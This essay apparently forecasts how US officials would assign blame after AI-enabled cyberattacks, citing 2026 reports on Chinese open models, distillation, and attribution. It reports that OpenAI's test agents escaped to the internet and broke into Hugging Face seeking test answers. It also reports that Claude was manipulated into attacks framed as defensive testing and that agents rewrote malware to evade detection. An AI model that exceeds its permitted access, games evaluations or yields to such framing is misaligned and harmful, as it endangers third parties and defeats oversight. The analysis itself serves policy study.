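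International law therefore doesn't support blaming China for attacking the hospitals just because the model was Chinese. It might support a claim that China failed to control a known danger, depending on what its officials knew. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly distinguishes the Chinese Communist Party's own use of AI systems from the dependence and vulnerabilities that spread with Chinese models "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Both may be good reasons for an American company to avoid a model, but only the Party's own use involves an act by the Chinese state.

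### What the developer could have done

The company is easier to blame than the state. According to the House chairs, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weights model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. They said its ability matched that of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US standards institute NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weights model so far at cyber operations.

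Suppose a developer knew from its own tests that its model could find security flaws in software, and published the parameters with no safeguards. It could foresee attacks on poorly defended places such as hospitals. It could have offered the model through its own servers, where it could watch for abuse, or delayed publication while software companies repaired the flaws. Once it published the files it could not recall them, and patients had no say in the decision. In that case the developer took a serious and avoidable risk with other people's lives, and it would be fair to hold it partly responsible even if the attacker were never found.

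Leaving out safeguards is a less serious charge against the company than publishing such a capable model at all. The chairs say that someone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If so, including them might have stopped a teenager but not a well-funded gang. The company could reply that defenders use open models too, and that the attacker would otherwise have chosen a different one. That reply is weaker the further ahead of the alternatives the model was, so it would be much more convincing for the world's tenth-best open model than for the best.

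Courts have not settled whether a foreign developer is liable for harm caused by its open model. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the American company Meta. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the deploying company's liability may be relatively clear, but the foreign developer's responsibility remains "legally unsettled". A rule strict enough to make Zhipu liable would also make Meta liable in that example, so American officials may prefer to denounce the Chinese developer without stating a general rule.

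### The accusations and measures already prepared

Much of what officials would need for an accusation existed by the end of 2026. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* mentioned that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. Axios published its main story on the subject on July 20, days after Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) retells that story in detail in *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026). Parts of the administration had tried to restrict foreign open models before, but officials who feared stifling innovation stopped a set of draft rules. Kimi K3's success and the departure of a business-friendly adviser had revived the effort. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) adds that officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings instead of an outright ban.

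| Measure | What had happened by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Putting several Chinese AI labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would block American access without a licence | Considered in 2025; Zhipu is on the list |
| Commerce rules against Chinese open models under supply-chain security powers | Drafted and circulated in summer 2025, then shelved |
| An order making US companies answer for data leaks if they use Chinese models | Considered |
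| Limits on government purchases | Under consideration in July 2026 |
| Sanctions on Chinese companies that copied American models | Threatened in July 2026 |
| Compulsory public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 |

The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a September bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. But AsiaOne reported that, by November 20, US officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action against Chinese AI companies". Some officials liked the disclosure plan because it might discourage the use of Chinese models without angering American industry or Beijing.

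House chairs Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, both Republicans, released their report on the same day. They had opened the investigation in April with questions to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. They compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove, and write that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". The press release, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), is headlined "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models".

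The chairs' evidence of dependence on Chinese models is stronger than the headline suggests, but less of it concerns attacks. IANS reported that Chinese models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day between Airbnb and its guests and hosts. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers. The committees accepted that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. After a catastrophe, a politician could present the report as a warning that the government had ignored, even though this evidence doesn't show that any Chinese developer or official intends to harm anyone.

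The measures in the table are similarly limited, because an attacker who has already downloaded the files won't disclose them, doesn't sell to the government and needs no licence. Sanctions might persuade Chinese developers to be more careful with later models. The other measures mainly affect lawful customers such as Airbnb.

### Whose capability was it?

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies used proxies and shared accounts to collect billions of tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely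 with Chinese government awareness". They also say distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it. For example, they say Moonshot AI took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

China's foreign ministry rejected the charge the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributing China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

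If Kimi K3 were the model on the hospital servers, the advisory would help anyone who wanted to blame an American company. They could use the US government's own account to argue that the model learned its dangerous skills from Claude, and quote Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said on the day of the advisory, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." The victims' lawyers and the president's opponents could make this argument without difficulty. Beijing would find it awkward, having denied the distillation, but could say that Washington must either withdraw the accusation or accept a share of the blame.

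The counter-claim is weak as an argument about responsibility. According to the agencies, the American developers did not publish their parameters, and the Chinese companies broke the developers' terms of use to get the data. At most, the Americans failed to prevent the copying. The skills that the advisory lists for DeepSeek include legal work, creative writing and agentic functions, and those for Moonshot AI include software engineering, which is closer to hacking. It would be hard to prove or disprove that a particular skill in the finished model came from Claude's answers rather than the rest of its training, so politicians could repeat the counter-claim as safely as the charge that China let the attack happen.

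After an attack, people would probably also bring up the advisory's remark about "awareness" again. It refers to officials knowing that companies were copying models, but people could easily quote it as if officials had known about the attack.

Some attacks already involve both countries' products. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found a directory that the operators of an intrusion campaign had left open on a server. Its report, *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026), describes intrusions in Afghanistan, Thailand and Taiwan, and copies of web pages from the D.C. Council and a Pennsylvania county, apparently made to steal passwords. Claude Code issued the commands and kept the sessions running, while a DeepSeek model did the reasoning and wrote the scripts.

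An American official could truthfully say that a Chinese model planned these intrusions, and a Chinese official that an American program carried them out. The name "Claude Code" alone wouldn't show that a Claude model took part, because users can connect the program to other companies' models. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) describes an attacker who used the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 in Claude Code sessions.

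Hunt.io suspects people in China mostly for reasons unrelated to the models. The operators wrote their notes in Simplified Chinese, used a cluster of servers in Hong Kong, and chose targets that fit known Chinese intelligence interests. Hunt.io still declined to name a group. It could tell which product did what only because the operators had left their logs exposed, and an attacker planning a catastrophe might be more careful. Hunt.io later reported a second campaign, with different servers and targets, in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026).

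### The likely official line and first response

South Korea has been through a small version of this scenario. In late September and early October 2026, someone used AI agents to break into banks and other financial firms there. Officials suspected that the attacker had used a Chinese tool, ARTEX (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The American security firm CrowdStrike found that the attacker had mainly run ARTEX on a DeepSeek model and was probably a Chinese speaker motivated by money. By mid-October, the attacks had hit 16 firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

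After a bank hack involving a Chinese-made AI agent, South Korean officials did little to blame China. President Lee Jae-myung spoke about how easily people without special skills could now hack using AI. Police warned that an internet address doesn't establish where an attacker is. The chairman of the financial regulator admitted that the government's early response had been inadequate, parliament summoned the heads of five banks, and regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of 555 firms. AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that the developer withdrew the tool and denied responsibility for illegal use, while China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case.

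The case shows that a government does not have to blame China when an attacker uses a Chinese tool and a Chinese model. But it is a poor guide to what Washington would do, because nobody died, the motive looked criminal, and South Korea has to consider its relations with China, a large neighbour and trading partner. The House chairs have already cited the same attacks as "an early warning" to Americans about Chinese models, although the attacker also used American products.

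This prediction is an inference that assumes mass deaths in the United States, an unknown operator, and relations with China much as they were in late 2026. The White House would probably say within days that a Chinese AI model had attacked American hospitals and that Beijing must answer for what its companies release. It would probably not accuse the Chinese state of ordering the attack. Blaming Beijing for the release is hard to refute, and most of the wording is already in the House report and the September advisory. It would also do less damage to relations with China, since Trump and Xi Jinping were holding talks as recently as September. Members of Congress have less to lose from damaged relations, so they would go further, and some would say that China had attacked the country.

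The first binding measures would probably be restrictions on Chinese models, starting with government purchases and critical infrastructure, and sanctions or an Entity List entry for the developer. Officials could revive already drafted rules much faster than they could write new security standards for hospitals. A ban on all open models is less likely, because Congress wants American open models to replace Chinese ones. Private companies would probably get time to comply, since DoorDash, for example, would need a long time to replace a single model. Beijing would call the charge a smear, describe the developer as a victim of misuse, and accuse Washington of attacking a competitor. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Chinese commentators who had already made that last argument in July.

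The prediction about blame would be too mild if, within the first month, the president or a cabinet member accused the Chinese government of ordering the attack, with no public evidence about the operator. It would be too harsh if senior officials kept telling the public that the model's origin didn't identify the attacker, as the South Korean police did with internet addresses. The policy forecast would be wrong if the first binding measure dealt with hospital security or applied equally to American and Chinese open models, or if three months passed with no new restriction on Chinese ones. The forecast of Beijing's response would be wrong if it let foreign investigators see the developer's safety tests and release records.

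## What would happen after an AI-enabled cyberattack of unclear origin?

Suppose that AI agents shut down water pumps, traffic signals and hospital networks in several American cities in a single night. Dozens of people die, and nobody claims responsibility. Officials would have a few rented servers and some hacking tools that anyone can download, but no open-weights model whose developer they could name. The suspects would include several governments and many criminal gangs, and the agents might even have acted without orders. China would be high on the list, with good reason. According to Nayak and colleagues, the Volt Typhoon intruders, whom CISA linked to China, kept their access to American critical infrastructure for at least five years.

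### How investigators identify an attacker

Investigators attribute an attack mostly by comparing it with earlier attacks whose culprits they think they know. Attackers need servers, domain names and accounts, and groups tend to reuse them because setting up new ones takes money and effort. Programmers also reuse code, so finding the same unusual code in two attacks can connect them. Investigators also look at the attackers' habits, such as their working hours, their holidays, the language of their notes and the targets they choose. Intelligence agencies may have informants, intercepted messages or access to the attackers' computers, and usually only these sources reveal who gave the order.

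Attackers can fake the servers, code and habits that investigators use to identify them. Russian military hackers disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that imitated North Korean code, and some researchers at first suspected North Korea or China. Investigators therefore want several clues that point to the same attacker and would be hard to fake together.

Suppose investigators initially think there is a 30% chance that the Chinese state is responsible (the numbers here are invented). They then find a familiar server, a familiar tool and activity during Chinese office hours, each four times as likely if the Chinese state did it as if someone else did. If the clues are independent, the odds are multiplied by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the chance rises to 96%. If they amount to one clue, because anyone copying an older Chinese attack would have reproduced all three, the chance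 rises only to 63%.

Gathering this evidence takes weeks at best. The FBI accused North Korea 25 days after the Sony Pictures attack came to light in November 2014. American agencies called the SolarWinds espionage campaign "likely Russian in origin" about three weeks after its discovery in December 2020, and named Russia's foreign intelligence service four months after the discovery. The public accusation over NotPetya came almost eight months after the attack.

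Some groups work for much longer before the authorities publicly act against them. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) describes a contractor group, which the FBI calls QTFY, that served a Nanjing company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. The group operated from May 2018 until June 2026, and the US Justice Department seized its domains that August. Agencies may know the culprit long before they say so, but a president who wants to accuse someone on the first evening can't count on them already knowing.

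### What AI agents hide and what they leave behind

Investigators used to suspect a government when an attack hit many well-defended targets at once, because few others had enough skilled staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) advises against still relying on that inference. In its cases, a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, unconnected criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled people.

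Code has become less informative too. A group that Anthropic associates with Russian state espionage had agents rewrite its malware whenever a security product recognised it, so two versions from the same group might have little in common. Unrelated attackers also download the same public agent software, which makes their tools look alike. Models can write fluently in languages the attacker doesn't know, and agents keep working while their operator sleeps. If agents reduced the value of the tool and the office hours in the example from 4 to 1.2 each, the three independent clues would bring the chance of Chinese responsibility to 71% instead of 96%.

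Agents also create new evidence, since a closed model's developer may have logs of the attack, but these logs can lead investigators to the wrong person. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with one victim's access key, so the activity would have appeared under that victim's account. Lee also complains that Chinese AI companies don't report criminal use of their products.

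Agents also often keep detailed notes, because a later session or another operator needs to know what they have done. In summer 2026, the Israeli security firm Dream found nearly 1,400 files from an AI-run attack in an online archive, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Lee writes that up to eight agents worked for four days in early July. They mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records before turning to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies.

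Even with the attackers' files, Dream could not determine which model they had used. It found strong evidence that they spoke Chinese and wrote in the simplified characters used on the mainland, but OODA Loop notes that Dream did not attribute the attack to any group. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that monitoring units at Taiwan's digital ministry had noticed the activity in July. The ministry confirmed the attack without naming a source, although few governments have more reason to suspect Beijing or a public more ready to believe the charge. However, the ministry reported no disruption, so it had less to explain than a government would if dozens of its citizens had died.

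### The GTG-1002 accusation

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on November 13, 2025, described an operation the company detected in mid-September. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. They got Claude to take part by presenting the work as defensive security testing. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company spent ten days mapping the operation while it banned accounts, notified victims and coordinated with authorities.

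In the report's summary, Anthropic attributes all this to "a Chinese state-sponsored group", which it named GTG-1002. The remaining pages explain how the attack worked but give no evidence of who was behind it. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times story in The Star, reported that the company expressed "high confidence" in its assessment but had not disclosed how it identified the hackers.

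In an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons for linking the campaign to the Chinese state. He said the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and the targets matched what the Ministry of State Security would want. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not reveal.

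The overlap with earlier hackers could be strong evidence, but outsiders can't judge it without seeing the data. The office hours are much weaker evidence, since Beijing shares its time zone with Taipei, Singapore and Perth, although the holiday narrows the possibilities. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. The public had to trust the company's account, though these partners could check at least part of it.

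Most of the critics were more interested in how autonomous the attack had been than in who ordered it. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but wanted to know what AI had added to ordinary tools. The Stack quoted a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value" and complained that it lacked even an "attribution hint". Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them. Saade thought they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. The choice of model would also make sense if the hackers were less disciplined than a state service, or if somebody wanted China to get the blame. Klein's undisclosed evidence might rule out both possibilities.

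A congressional inquiry soon took the accusation as given. On November 26, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify at a hearing in December. In the letter, three Republican chairmen referred to "a PRC state-sponsored group" and warned of what attackers linked to China could now do with American AI. All twelve footnotes cite Anthropic's report or a Wall Street Journal article published the same day. The chairmen asked for testimony and proposed no action against China, so they had little need to check the attribution. But anyone who later cited the letter would seem to have Congress as a source as well as Anthropic.

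Within a day, Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking, though he was not familiar with the report. Chinese officials make such accusations themselves. A month earlier, the Ministry of State Security had accused the American NSA of attacking China's national time centre (Fortune, 2025).

By September 2026, Anthropic was describing the campaign as "suspected state-sponsored". It didn't explain why it had added "suspected", which may just reflect its house style, since the 2026 report uses the same phrase for other groups. A company can make that kind of change almost unnoticed, but a president who had retaliated based on the earlier wording would find it much harder.

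### How sure does the public want to be?

In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Jardine, Porter and Shandler tested how certain the government must be before Americans will support retaliation for a cyberattack. Their 2,025 participants compared pairs of hypothetical attacks and chose which response they preferred. In one typical pair, described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence sources were 70% certain that China was responsible for one attack and 40% certain that Britain was responsible for the other. The researchers also varied the proposed retaliation and the risk of escalation, which let them estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

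Public support for retaliation fell as certainty about who was responsible fell, and the threshold for support was about 60% certainty. At 50% certainty, people leaned more towards retaliation against China than against Britain, and whether the suspect was a rival or an ally mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

A threshold of 60% is low. In American intelligence reports, "likely" means a probability of 55–80%, so an attribution that analysts call likely could meet it. The threshold also leaves up to a 40% chance of retaliating against the wrong country. The participants knew the exact level of certainty because the researchers told them, but after a real attack, the president would decide which assessment to publish and how to describe it. The threshold would therefore restrain the president only if somebody else told the public how uncertain the evidence was.

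Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied the kind of attack, its effects, the certainty of attribution and the timing. They found high support for retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. Uncertain attribution and a long delay before discovery both reduced that support. If waiting to respond has a similar effect, a president who waits for certainty could lose as much support from the delay as he or she gains from the certainty. This would give hawkish leaders a reason to accuse early that is missing from the decision model.

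Other researchers have found that an attack's severity does matter. According to The World (2022), Leal and Musgrave found that support for harsher retaliation rises steadily with how severe people judge an attack to be, and that the public prefers to retaliate by cyber means. In experiments with 2,028 people, described in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) found support for retaliation when cyberattacks caused casualties. These findings may be consistent with earlier ones if people want some response to almost any attack but a harsh one only when the harm is great. An attack that killed dozens would then produce much stronger demands for retaliation than the espionage in most real cases.

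After a cyberattack of unclear origin, a president may prefer to accuse a rival other than the likeliest suspect, or to say that little has happened. President Trump did both after the SolarWinds hack. He wrote that the media had exaggerated it and that everything was "under control", and he suggested that China might have done it, a day after the secretary of state had blamed Russia. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reported that a survey after the hack's discovery found Americans sceptical about retaliating, despite calls from both parties to do so. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* found American opinion polarised over cyber threats, particularly the threat from Russia.

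People also suspect a culprit when nobody names one. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy a story about an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. Depending on the version, the attackers were the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no named sponsor, and they used either weapons or cyber means. Of the 245 cadets who read about insurgents with no named sponsor, 104 thought no state supported them, but 44 suspected Iran, 20 Russia and 29 China, though the story gave no reason to suspect China.

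The cadets were more likely to escalate after attacks that a state could deny, but their responses were milder than those to open attacks. The scoring may explain part of the higher escalation rate, because bombing in response to a cyberattack counts as escalation, while an armed attack by a national army leaves less room to escalate. Cadets also tend to be more hawkish than civilians, and they were thinking about soldiers abroad. Even so, the result suggests that uncertainty about who sponsored an attack at home wouldn't stop demands for action, though it might moderate them.

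### The Robot Insurgency exercises

In 2025 the research organisation RAND explored what a president's advisers might recommend in a situation close to this one. It ran a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting that spring (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The players acted as cabinet-level members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former officials, including seven at the level of principals, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between groups; the third had one official and eleven analysts, while the fourth had only officials.

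The players first learned that a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country, and similar attacks were occurring around the world. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half of the game, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. These agents were spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

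All four groups spent part of the first half debating who was responsible and whether China was involved, because nearly everything else depended on the answer. The table's final column is an inference about what would happen if they guessed wrong.

| Suspected culprit | Response the players favoured | Danger if the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | War with a country that is also under attack |
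| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it | The attacker may help to direct the investigation |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading | China learns which American defences have failed, and may have caused the failure |

The players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it. To contain the agents, each government would have to tell the other which of its networks were infected and perhaps let foreign engineers help isolate them. No Chinese leader would do that while American forces were moving towards Taiwan, nor would an American president who believed that China had just killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If the United States had mobilised on the second day, it would have had to ask Beijing for help on the eighth, when Chinese forces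 would probably have been on alert and the agents would have been spreading all week.

Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming inclined the players towards forceful and disruptive preventive measures. They also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. Beijing might find it hard to tell deployments meant to deter from preparations to attack, so a president could make cooperation harder even without accusing anyone.

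The players did identify some "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, including command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised
- preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

These measures can still do harm. Isolating a data centre can cut off hospitals and payment systems that depend on it, and the players worried about the economic and social effects of emergency shutdowns. They also doubted that the government could shut down the right systems, since it would need a list of them and help from the companies that own them, some of which are abroad. The players also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for communications that the attackers could not compromise. In every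 run, they wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI agents, set up before any crisis. The backup systems and secure communications would also help against a human attacker.

The no-regret measures would also give a president something to announce on the first evening without naming a culprit, but the exercises provide little evidence about whether a president would do so. The players advised an imaginary president who faced no election, and nobody represented voters, the opposition party or a television network. Nobody played the Chinese government either, so the cooperation that the players wanted in the second half was untested. It might deny that its networks were infected, or suspect that the agents were an American weapon.

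RAND also decided in advance that AI agents were responsible, because its researchers chose to emphasise loss of control over AI, and told the players this as fact after a week. In reality, investigators might take months to establish it, and many people who had spent a week blaming China might reject the finding. The published report describes what the players discussed but not how many favoured each response, so readers can't tell from it how often such advisers would recommend mobilising before they knew who was responsible.

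### The first week

This forecast is an inference that assumes dozens of deaths in the United States, a few traces of Chinese-speaking operators, no claim of responsibility, and relations with China much as they were in late 2026.

| Day | Who speaks | Likely message and confidence | How hard it is to retract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mayors, utilities, CISA, the president | There has been an attack and the government will find the culprit | Easy, unless someone rules out a foreign attacker |
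| 2 | Members of Congress, unnamed officials | China probably did it; certain in tone, with little evidence | Easy for officials who stay anonymous, embarrassing for legislators |
| 3 | Security companies, AI developers | The operators seem to be Chinese speakers or linked to China; "moderate" or "high" confidence | Fairly easy for the companies, but early headlines will persist |
| 4 | China's foreign ministry | China had nothing to do with it and wants to see evidence; complete confidence | Very hard if a Chinese operator turns up later |
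| 5 | US security agencies | Technical advice, and perhaps that a China-linked group is "likely" responsible | Fairly easy, because the statement admits doubt |
| 6 | The president | "Chinese hackers" did this and China must answer for it; no stated doubt | Hard, though the wording leaves some room |
| 7 | Cabinet members, congressional leaders, allies | Sanctions, hearings and military precautions; allies ask to see the evidence | Hardest, once forces have moved |

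The order of these events is more certain than the exact days. Legislators, who have less to lose from a mistake, would speak early. Security companies compete to publish first, and an AI developer whose product the attackers had used might prefer the public to believe that a powerful foreign state, rather than a small gang, got past its safeguards. Beijing might answer earlier than the fourth day if an American official named China sooner. It replied within a day to both Anthropic's accusation and the American advisory on distillation, urging Washington in the second case to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" (La Nación, 2026).

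The agencies' statement on the fifth day is the least certain entry. Attribution within a week would be much faster than it was for SolarWinds or Sony, so the agencies might offer only technical advice. The president would probably speak publicly anyway. By then, the unnamed officials and the security companies would be quoting one another, much as the House letter cited both Anthropic's report and a newspaper article about it, so a few observations about language would look like several independent sources.

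"Chinese hackers" is a convenient phrase for a president because it can mean employees of the Chinese state, criminals in Shanghai or anyone who writes in Chinese. Listeners would mostly hear an accusation against Beijing. If investigators later found that a criminal gang was responsible, the president could claim to have meant the gang and blame China for sheltering it. The president could then still accuse China of letting the attack happen, even with no developer to accuse.

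Some early statements would limit the president's later options. If the president called the attack an act of war, a mild response would look weak and a strong one could start a war. Claiming that Xi Jinping had ordered it would require evidence that intelligence agencies might be unwilling to publish even if it existed. Ruling China out on the first day would also be risky, because the opposition would bring up the mistake for years if evidence of Chinese involvement emerged. The safest public position would be that investigators don't yet know who was responsible.

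If a finding like RAND's arrived at the end of that week, officials would probably not withdraw the accusation outright. They could say the runaway agents originated in China, or that Chinese hackers had released them and lost control, and either claim might take months to check. Beijing would then have to decide whether to share information about its own infected networks with a government still blaming it.

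The forecast would be wrong if the president went the whole week without naming any country, as Taiwan's digital ministry did in August 2026, or if the agencies published firm evidence of who ordered the attack before the president spoke. It would be too mild if the United States attacked Chinese networks or forces within the week based on a "likely" attribution.

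## What would happen if a domestic frontier system failed?

An attack of unclear origin can turn out to come from the injured country's own AI industry. In a small example from July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. Five days after the intrusion became public, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, said the agents were its own. They had been taking an internal test of hacking ability and went looking for the answers.

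| Date in 2026 | Event | Public knowledge of the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission and start probing Hugging Face | None |
| July 9–13 | The agents carry out the main intrusion | None |
| July 16 | Hugging Face reports an attack by an autonomous AI system | AI agents of unknown origin |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents, and they make the connection to Hugging Face | AI agents of unknown origin |
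| July 21 | OpenAI says its own models were responsible | OpenAI |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | OpenAI, with an explanation |
| September 16 | Reuters reports the probing in May | OpenAI, over a longer period |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | A court may decide how far OpenAI is liable |

### Five days without an accusation

Hugging Face told its users in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model had powered the attack. The model might have been a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had defeated, or an open-weights one that had none. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and it named no person, company or country.

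The press didn't name a suspect either. The headlines of two July 20 articles, Underhill (2026), *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, and Fadilpašić (2026), *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*, refer only to an AI agent. A longer story from the same day, Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as believing the company caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". Delangue apparently still thought people were behind it, but didn't guess who.

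No official, politician or commentator quoted in the coverage of those five days accused a foreign state. Investigators may have privately suspected one, and someone on social media probably blamed China, but the suspicion did not enter public debate.

This is surprising because Washington was preoccupied with Chinese AI that week. Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, and on July 17 David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI czar, warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Semafor had reported that the White House had not ruled out action on open-source models because of concerns about China. Also on July 17, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in a thread about Kimi K3 that open-weights models are effectively "ungovernable", as ElcomSoft's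 *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* recounts. One of Hugging Face's two guesses about the attacker was an unrestricted open-weights model, and several of the best were Chinese, so anyone who wanted to blame China could have pointed to that possibility.

### How a Chinese model came to help the investigation

Hugging Face had logs of more than 17,000 actions by the agents and wanted AI models to help reconstruct what the agents had done. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Beijing developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left Hugging Face.

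China therefore appeared in the story as the maker of a useful tool. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cited the episode as evidence that a zero-sum view of American and Chinese AI could harm American security. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters that the fallout was giving Chinese open models another boost.

Sacks drew a different lesson before anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents they were. In a July 19 post, he argued that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform, adding, "We're only making ourselves less competitive." Strict refusals had hindered the defenders, but Hugging Face had expressly said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attacking models had been running with reduced safeguards, which made them less inclined to refuse.

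In a deadlier case, Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 could have weakened its investigation politically. If Hugging Face had traced the attack to an American company that denied responsibility, a politician who preferred a foreign culprit could have objected that the analysis relied on a model from Z.ai, which is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Hugging Face could have repeated the analysis with another model, but news outlets would have reported the objection before the new results.

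### Who took the blame after July 21

At first, Delangue said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). A week later, he wanted OpenAI to release the agents' full activity logs and commit $100 million of computing resources to cyber defence (Sen, 2026, *Trump Considers AI Controls After OpenAI Breach*).

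Others were harsher from the start. Common Dreams quoted David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, who refused to celebrate OpenAI for telling people about a danger it had created. *The AI Attack Was American But the Defense Was Chinese* (2026), a commentary on the site Foreign Policy In Focus, called the American AI industry "incapable of restraining its own models". In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the intrusion with the Morris worm of 1988, another escaped experiment, which led to a conviction.

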